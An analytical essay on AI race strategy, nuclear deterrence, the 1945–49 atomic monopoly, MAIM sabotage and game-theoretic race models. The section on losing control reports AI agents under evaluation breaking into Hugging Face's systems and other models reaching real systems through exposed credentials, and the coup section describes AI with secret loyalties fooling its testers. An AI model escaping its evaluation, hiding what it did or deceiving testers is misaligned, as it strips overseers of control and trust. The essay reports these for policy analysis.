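A leader with much better weapons might threaten a country until it let inspectors into its data centres. That would be far riskier against a country with a secure nuclear arsenal. Fearon says that the stronger side usually won conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons, but that nuclear weapons make these conflicts more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. A government facing a demand to give up superintelligence while its enemy keeps it would probably accept a very high risk.

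Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might get around this by producing "superweapons". Some would give a state "subnuclear dominance", meaning it could subdue its enemies in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Others would remove even that fear and give it a "strategic monopoly", for example by locating enemy submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down any missiles launched in reply. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the only nation with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic, and he still needed about two years.

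Fearon replies that we can't usefully discuss policy if we may imagine any power that the laws of physics allow, so he looks for limits. Even a superintelligence couldn't predict a general's plan of attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private. To disarm a nuclear power, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. That involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. Fearon doesn't see how AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

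Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion after considering three ways to prevent retaliation. A country could destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down its missiles. Each has cheap countermeasures. The rival can hide launchers under netting and build decoys. Its submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and a single one that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the country. On missile defence, Winter-Levy cites talk of spending $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's.

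*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth the gamble. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the strike destroys the whole arsenal, $V$ the value of winning, $D$ the damage from retaliation and $I$ the cost of the attack itself. The attacker breaks even when $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0$, so the smallest prize worth the risk is

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

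The table sets the damage from retaliation at 100 and the cost of the attack at 1.

| Chance of destroying the whole arsenal | Smallest prize worth the risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 |

Even with a 90% chance of success, an attack is worthwhile only if winning is worth at least about an eighth of the damage that retaliation would do, which could be the destruction of most of the attacker's cities. No ordinary dispute is worth that much. But a government that believes superintelligence will decide who rules the world might value winning as much as avoiding that damage, and then a chance of just over 50% would be enough. Deterrence is therefore weakest when leaders believe this.

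*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the AI race as different from a nuclear standoff because it assumes that the first country with AGI would dominate the other so completely that the other could not threaten a second strike. Anyone who argues that a lead in AI would let a country stop its rivals has to show this, because the losing country would still have its nuclear-armed submarines.

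The formula also treats a strike that leaves any weapons intact as a complete failure, and nuclear strategists disagree about that. As Winter-Levy explains, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, since the other 10% would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If limiting the damage is worthwhile, AI could make American threats more credible well before it made a perfect first strike possible.

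### Can cheaper weapons break the stalemate?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case on the other side. Pimpale thinks the obstacles to a disarming strike have mostly been financial. If AI does most of the intellectual work, the cost of developing and making military hardware could fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford huge networks of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to shoot down any missiles that survived the strike. Its rival couldn't build countermeasures fast enough, because the rival's costs would have stayed the same.

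Pimpale's numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the article's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. The advantage is reversed once an interceptor costs $100,000, but that requires a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would make interceptors as expensive as missiles, and the rival could then regain the advantage with cheap decoys.

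A tenfold fall in costs would itself be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have between about a third and a half of their costs. To reach a tenth, they would also have to cut production costs, which include materials and technicians' wages, by more than two-thirds. Pimpale expects bigger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add a lot to the price, and in components that are expensive mainly because companies make so few of them.

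The argument also depends on a wide gap between the two sides' AI. If a rival is six months behind, its costs will start to fall six months after the leader's, long before the leader has finished a network of satellites. But the leader doesn't need superintelligence, only AI that can do most of an engineer's desk work while the rival's can't.

Whether a leader could stop a rival depends heavily on how quickly the rival adapts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. Decoys and netting take far less time, but they don't solve every problem. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. Even then, Winter-Levy says,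 the Navy could never have destroyed them all at once.

A rival would see thousands of new satellites going up and have years to respond, but it might not notice if the leader's AI got better at interpreting data the leader already collects. RAND researchers warned that even a modest improvement in combining data on enemy missiles could undermine stability, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). But AI would also help the side that is hiding, for instance with underwater drones that imitate submarines, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The leader could then never be sure that it had found everything. Lalwani asks whether a president would stake the country on an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

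In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to become more resilient to fast-changing AI weapons instead of trying to win the race or limit its pace. A follower could take the same advice. Nuclear deterrence will probably hold against a leader that is only months ahead. The main uncertainty is a very fast takeoff, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy say could create dangerous periods before anyone had time to adapt.

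### How long AI takes to become military power

All of this requires the leader to turn better AI into weapons that work. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how general-purpose technologies such as electricity change armed forces. The effects were broad but slow, and often came indirectly, through a more productive economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from this that better AI probably won't lead quickly to dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Someone has to build the factories that make these weapons, and soldiers have to learn to use them.

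A superintelligence might be much quicker than the engineers and officers who adapted to electricity. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) gives the example of Willow Run, where the American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory during the Second World War. Three years after the request, the factory was producing a bomber every hour. The *AI 2027* team expects superintelligence to bring about a comparable industrial change in about one year, though Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is sceptical.

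Even one year may be too long to wait for new factories. If the American lead is between six months and a year, as the earlier estimates suggest, a follower that kept pace could have its own superintelligence before the factories were running. The leader would then have to rely on software and on weapons it already had, or find a way to extend its lead.

### Blocking with less than superintelligence

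A leader may not need superintelligence to stop a rival. A government can already restrict access to chips and, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, sabotage data centres. Building Pimpale's cheaper weapons would require only good automated engineers.

A leader could also work in stages, using ordinary means to gain time and then superintelligence to make its advantage last. Suppose it is six months ahead and uses sabotage to cut its rival to a third of its normal speed for a year. In that year the leader makes twelve months of progress and the rival makes four. The lead grows to fourteen months, measured at the rival's normal speed. That might be enough time to use a first superintelligence to build factories and weapons before the rival has a superintelligence of its own. This approach seems more plausible than a single decisive blow, and it works even if capability rises smoothly.

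The plan has two weaknesses. First, the leader would owe much of its success to advantages it had before it led in AI, such as its influence over chip makers, its intelligence services and its armed forces. A company that was a few months ahead but had none of these couldn't carry out the plan without a government. Second, a follower only months behind could soon do the same to the leader, so the leader would have to begin early, while its rival could still retaliate, and keep up the pressure.

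### The American atomic monopoly

The closest historical test is the atomic bomb. The United States exploded the first one on 16 July 1945 but didn't prevent the Soviet Union from testing its own on 29 August 1949. That lead of just over four years was several times longer than the American lead in AI, and the technical threshold was about as clean as any in history, because an explosion either is nuclear or isn't.

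Alexander thinks the logic of attacking was sound, because a country with atomic bombs whose rival will soon have them can either win now or give up its advantage. He attributes American restraint to decency. That may have been part of it, but the United States also had very few bombs for most of those years. The historian David Alan Rosenberg gives the figures in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983).

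| Date | Bombs in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 |
| July 1946 | 9 |
| July 1947 | 13 |
| July 1948 | 50 |

None of these bombs was ready to use. It took 39 men more than two days to assemble one, and through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet Union was building its bomb.

By 1949 the American stockpile was well over 100 atomic bombs. A military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But the committee didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. That army gave the Soviet Union a deterrent before it had an atomic bomb. In June 1948 Stalin was confident enough to blockade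 West Berlin, and the American bombers that flew to Britain in response weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons.

American officials also tried to deny the Soviet Union materials, much as their successors now try to deny China chips. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, set out to control the world's high-grade uranium ore. He thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore of its own. But it found enough in Central Asia and the parts of Europe it occupied.

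The United States also proposed a deal. In June 1946 its envoy Bernard Baruch called for an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, with no veto over punishments for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. It abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan that December, and the Security Council never adopted it. Neither side would give up its advantage first, and the deal that Aschenbrenner proposes faces the same difficulty.

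A few people did argue for using force. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control. Alexander also mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured attacking, though his best-known remark about it dates from 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Calls for war were loudest that year. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace, the government disowned the speech, and President Truman told the country that the United States didn't believe in preventive war.

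Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked attack, and didn't want to start another war. They also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later.

The comparison with atomic bombs may understate what a leader in AI could do. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could help design its successor, and its owner could run many copies of it from the first day. Alexander suggests that it might also bring about regime change without bloodshed, which a president might order far more readily than the bombing of 70 cities.

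In other ways a leader in AI would be worse off than Truman. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons before 1949, whereas China already has hundreds. It would also be harder to tell when a monopoly began or ended. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test on paper filters, but some senior officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. The Modern War Institute essay points out that there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. A government could delay for months because it wasn't sure its own system had crossed the threshold, then attack after its rival had crossed it too.

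## What a rival held below superintelligence could still do

Suppose the leader builds superintelligence and manages to stop its rival just short of it. How much this achieves depends on which harm the leader was worried about. The critic doubts it would achieve much, and suspects that near-superintelligent systems in an authoritarian state are "sufficient to cause many of these harms". The harms the critic has in mind are a regime that fixes its values in place for good and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. The critic doesn't argue the claim separately for each harm, and it holds much better for some harms than for others.

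### Repression and coups

A dictatorship can watch its people closely with AI far below superintelligence. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants for a population of 16 million, and it still couldn't listen to everyone. If a state recorded everything 1.4 billion people said, at 16,000 words each per day, it would collect roughly 30 trillion tokens a day. If a small model cost ten cents per million tokens, reading it all would cost about $3 million a day, or $1.1 billion a year. The state would also have to pay for microphones and transcription, but China already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on public security.

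A ruler also needs people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power and wanted elite KGB troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. This requires AI that can do those people's jobs, which is roughly AGI, and drones or robots for the physical work. Less might suffice, because a ruler needs only enough obedient forces to hold the capital and frighten everyone else.

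The head of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into the AI. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. The AI would have to fool its testers, which doesn't obviously require more than AGI. Dictators also have reason to fear this, because the engineers who build their AI could turn it against them.

The most demanding route is for a small group to get exclusive use of AI that is superhuman at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Near-superintelligent systems could be good enough at all four. The group would have an advantage over its fellow citizens, who have nothing comparable, so a better system in another country wouldn't necessarily help those citizens.

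Holding a rival just below superintelligence does very little to prevent a coup in the rival's country, and it may make one more likely in the leading country. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no faction has them to itself. A leader that keeps its best models secret to stay ahead of its rivals does the opposite.

### Rule without an end

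Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the successors wanted something else, the people rebelled or another country invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

First, the institution has to preserve its goals. It can store them digitally, for instance as AI systems that have those goals, and keep copies in many places. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies every year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. Over a million years, the chance of this happening is about $10^{-14}$. This estimate holds for ordinary accidents, but not if an enemy attacks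 every site at once.

The institution also has to apply old goals to new situations, which is where human successors tend to drift. An AI institution could restart the original systems from storage and consult them about new cases. It could then have AI govern in place of officials, who grow old and change their minds. None of this requires superintelligence, but it does require AI that reliably does what the regime wants. A regime that can't get such AI may lose control of what it has built.

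The remaining danger is invasion, and the argument supports the critic less on this point. Finnveden and colleagues have in mind an institution set up by most of the world's economic and military powers and strong enough to defend itself against any outside threat. A rival with a superintelligent opponent wouldn't be in that position. It couldn't permanently impose its values on the whole world, and it would keep power at home only as long as the leader couldn't or wouldn't remove it.

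A blocked regime might still last a very long time if it has nuclear weapons that the leader can't destroy. The leader also might not want to intervene. In the early 1990s, when the United States was probably stronger relative to other countries than it has ever been, it drove Iraq out of Kuwait but did little about Russia's war in Chechnya. People living under a blocked regime could get as little outside help as the Chechens did.

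### Losing control of weaker systems

A misaligned AI can escape human control without being superintelligent. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, assesses an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident.

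Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most of that summer's cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

People stopped the Hugging Face incident, and a break-in is far less serious than a catastrophe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring. It worries that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

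A misaligned system could cause a catastrophe by overpowering everyone who tried to stop it, or by doing enormous damage before anyone could. Overpowering everyone would be much harder if the leader had superintelligence, because the leader's systems could hunt down any that escaped. But a system doesn't have to be the strongest in the world to do enormous damage quickly. Hundreds of thousands of copies of a system as good as the best virologists and hackers could probably do it, although this has never happened.

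Holding the rival back should still lower the risk. The panel expects agents to become harder to monitor and better at finding loopholes as they grow more capable, so a less capable system should be easier to control. But the rival would go on running the AI it had, year after year. The critic gives the formula for this kind of risk. If a catastrophe has a chance $p$ of happening each year, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is

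$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the risk over a century is 63%. If blocking the last step halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, the risk over a century would fall to 39%. These rates are invented, but they show that even a large reduction in yearly risk can leave a high risk overall.

AI can also cause a disaster without any goal of its own. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The Soviet Union also developed Dead Hand, a system meant to order retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The critic worries that a state in a total war would be tempted to let AI plan and launch nuclear strikes in case it lost contact with its forces. A state could do that with AI much weaker than a superintelligence, and a single mistake could cause a disaster.

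### Attacks with cheap models

Attackers are already doing harm with models well behind the frontier. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dated 24 November, describes attacks the agency had seen since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers run automated hacking tools, originally designed to help organisations test their own defences, on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

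The NCSC found that these attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The speed, persistence and cost of attacks have changed. Suppose one organisation in 200 has left a password or key exposed. A team that checks 20 organisations a week will find one about every ten weeks, while a program that checks 20,000 a week will find about 100 in that week. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC has seen, and the tools are noisy enough to be easy to detect, at least for now.

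The rise was recent. As late as 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Stopping a rival at the last step wouldn't prevent these attacks. The open models that attackers use are already on their computers, and no government can recall them. The leading open models are Chinese, and a Chinese company that wasn't allowed to build superintelligence could still make the attacks worse by publishing the weights of a near-superintelligent system. The critic thinks that when DeepSeek released R1, people focused too much on the company being Chinese and too little on the dangers of releasing such models without restrictions, which seems right for this kind of harm.

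More capable models matter more for sophisticated attacks. The NCSC said in a 2025 assessment that, in the near term, only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. By December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models was changing the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) attributes this warning to two AI models having solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. In November the agency's chief had said the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). A rival held just below superintelligence would have much better AI than the models that prompted these warnings.

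The leader's superintelligence could find and fix flaws before attackers used them, but organisations would still have to install the fixes, and many neglect even basic security. David Chismon of the NCSC, who co-wrote the November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because ideas for autonomous defence aren't mature enough to rely on.

Biological attacks may follow the same pattern with far worse results. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and infected nobody, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. A competent microbiologist could have pointed out the mistake. An expert-level AI could give such advice to anyone who had its weights and had removed its safeguards, though people would still have to do the laboratory work.

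### Domination of other countries

The best reply to the critic is that some harms depend on how capable a country's AI is compared with its victim's. A government can't conquer a better-armed country, for example, though it can spy on its own people whatever AI other countries have. If Amodei's main fear is Chinese military dominance, keeping China's AI well below America's would prevent much of what he fears, even if Chinese systems were extraordinarily capable by today's standards.

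Holding a rival back protects the leader better than it protects anyone else. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbered scale of AI levels, from the discussion of lead time, a rival held at level 29 couldn't dominate a leader at level 30 but might easily dominate a neighbour at level 15. The neighbour would be safe only if the leader was willing to defend it, as the United States defended Kuwait. If the leader shared its AI for defence, the neighbour would depend less on that willingness.

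The critic doubts that alliances would survive such an imbalance. An overwhelming advantage can drive allies away, and the critic cites how quickly China and the Soviet Union fell out in the 1960s despite their alliance. Smaller countries might come to fear the leader more than the rival, with some reason, because holding back the rival does not protect them from the leader.

The protection also lasts only as long as the rival stays below superintelligence. As the critic notes, a state with near-superintelligent systems is already close to deploying superintelligent ones. If the leader relaxed for a few months, the rival might catch up. A delay of months or years could still be valuable if the leader used it to strengthen other countries' defences. I think this is the most convincing case for holding a rival back, but it is much narrower than the claim that doing so would make the world safe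 from authoritarian AI.

The levels in the table are rough, and the one for a loss-of-control catastrophe is especially uncertain.

| Harm | AI it needs | Does blocking the last step prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance at home | Today's models | No |
| Coup with loyal AI forces | Roughly AGI, plus drones or robots | No |
| Permanent rule in one country | AGI that reliably obeys | No, unless outsiders remove the regime |
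| Permanent rule over the world | AGI that reliably obeys, plus most of the world's power | Mostly, while the block holds |
| Catastrophe from misaligned AI | Possibly near-superintelligent | Partly |
| Cyberattacks on poorly defended targets | Today's cheap models | No |
| Biological attack by a small group | Expert level in biology | No |
| Domination of the leader or countries it defends | Much better than the defenders' AI | Mostly, while the block holds |
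| Domination of undefended countries | Much better than the victim's AI | No |

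## How rivals respond before anyone crosses the threshold

A government that thinks the first owner of superintelligence will dominate everyone else will act before it knows whether that is true. It may race, sabotage rivals' projects or offer a deal, and it has the same reasons to do so if it is wrong. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues that the actual rate of progress matters less for peace than what decision-makers believe about it.

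The Cold War shows that a false belief about a rival's lead can help drive an arms buildup. In the late 1950s, many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which showed that the "missile gap" had never existed. By then, John F. Kennedy had won the presidency partly by promising to close it, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

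### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of how rivals would respond comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, a state sees a rival trying to build superintelligence alone. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of its AI, the state is at the rival's mercy. If the rival loses control, the state may perish along with everyone else. Since both outcomes threaten its survival, the state will sabotage the project before the rival completes it. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to begin.

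They describe the sabotage as a series of escalating steps. A state begins by spying on the developers' messages and devices. It then sabotages the project covertly, for example by making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. Next, it openly launches cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then fires missiles at them, and finally threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each side should know the order of the steps so that it doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

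The main trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build its successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year.

For MAIM to work, each side has to be able to tell a data centre running a recursion from one running a chatbot for the public. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether it complied. Each side's projects also have to stay vulnerable, which they compare to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could feel safe starting a war. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary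 one, and even rumours of such a plan could alarm a rival.

A state practising MAIM tries to make a rival's project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter a project even if the victim never finds out who was responsible.

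But a state may lose little by trying if the worst that can happen is that its project fails. Mueller and two RAND colleagues made this objection, pointing out that a state loses the same thing by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged. If success would be worth 100 times what the project cost, a state that cared only about the average result would go ahead unless sabotage had at least a 99% chance of working. The earlier discussion of backups and recovery gives little reason to expect sabotage to be that reliable.

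Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats of sabotage could steer a state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state still refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. That's plausible, but weaker than the original claim that states would expect their projects to fail.

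### A trigger that nobody can see

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. Fully automated research is a less clear trigger because AI has been taking over research gradually. By Anthropic's measure, Claude already leads 26% of the company's AI research. It isn't obvious whether a worried rival should act at 50%, 80% or 99%.

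In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a state can advance in steps so small that none of them justifies an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A rival that waits until research is fully automated may have almost no time left to respond. Abecassis also notes that developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can add abilities to a model after its initial training. A foreign intelligence service would know less than the developers do. Even METR's staff, who had access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate the speed-up there within a wide range.

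According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), spies can see chips, computing power and data centres fairly easily, but a new algorithm, a new model design or a better way of learning from data may leave no trace outside the company. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025 for roughly this reason. Work spread across a dozen or more laboratories is harder to follow than work in one place, and a breakthrough could come before anyone had pieced the evidence together. Spying also causes its own trouble, because the secrets that would reveal how close a rival is would also help the spy's country catch up.

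A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or it might miss a real breakthrough.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that a rival is about to cross the threshold. The state's spies raise the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. Only about 15% of their alarms will be correct. A cautious government would wait for better evidence, but one that thought missing a breakthrough was more than about five and a half times as bad as attacking by mistake would attack on every alarm. A government that believes the winner takes everything could well see missing a breakthrough as that much worse. Its rival knows this and may strike first.

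Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Finally, they don't think deterrence needs a precise trigger. American generals, for example, have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested this threat.

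The first reply is fair. The third is less convincing, because everyone would notice a cyberattack that took down a power grid, however vague the threat against it had been, whereas a company could automate the last part of its research without any visible event.

Inspections would help, but a state would first have to get its rival to accept them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give it the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspectors to detect. It would have to threaten other targets, which would be much more dangerous.

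He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place. Other states could monitor a limit on either, though it would also delay many of AI's benefits. OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss might also serve as the line, but outsiders can't measure a model's loss without the company's help.

### Why racing may defeat itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

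The first danger is war, because China would have a strong reason to attack an American project that would put it at America's mercy. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, which is hard to do with enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either. It would stop China from keeping up by stealing American research, but that would give China more reason to attack.

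The second danger is losing control of the AI, and the argument for this one depends on a gap in capability or time. If progress were gradual, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level. They would also have plenty of warning if a leader slowly pulled ahead, and could interfere long before it became dominant. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid or discontinuous jump. But a rapid jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the new systems. So people who want to race because they expect a clean gap should also expect a higher risk of losing control.

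Finally, a few people inside the winning country would control a weapon more powerful than any army. Katzke and Futerman think this could end liberal democracy in the United States even if the United States won.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative figures, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$ should therefore hold back too if

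$$10p > 2p + (1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these figures inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But if racing alone paid 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% sure. If it paid more than 10, racing would always be better, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether a government races therefore depends on how it weighs winning alone against the dangers that come with it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either dominate the United States or lose control. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, racing is rational. Their argument against racing is strongest against Aschenbrenner's case for it, which assumes a decisive advantage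 from the start. It is weaker against Amodei's 2025 case, in which the lead compounds and nobody has to cross a sudden threshold.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn these judgments into a model. A leader and a follower each choose whether to race or to pause. Four quantities determine the best choice:

- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is how far the leader is ahead of the follower. (It is not the gap between near-superintelligence and superintelligence.)
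- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, $C$, is how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, is how much luck affects who wins.

If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

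$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

A side that races while the other pauses gets a boost equal to 0.15 on the scale of the capability gap. In exchange, it accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A side that pauses can still win, only more slowly and with no risk. The expected payoff to side $i$, whose rival is $j$, is

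$$EU_i = P_i\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] + (1-P_i)\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C]$$

where $P_i$ is its chance of winning and $s$ is a side's chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins, which is 1 for a side that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Safe Harmony both sides pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each side wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, as in Katzke and Futerman's dilemma. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races.

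In one case, the winner takes everything ($W = 1$), luck matters little ($\sigma = 0.1$) and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good ($C = 2$). If the two sides are level and both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.50. A side that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, but the risk of catastrophe lowers its expected payoff to 0.45, so it does better to pause. But if the rival races, racing is better, with an expected payoff of 0.13 compared with −0.06 for pausing. The table shows what happens as the gap grows.

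| Capability gap | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Leader's best choice | Follower's best choice | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Do what the other does | Do what the other does | Trust |
| 0.1 | 73% | Do what the follower does | Race | Preemption |
| 0.2 | 88% | Pause | Race | Subversion |

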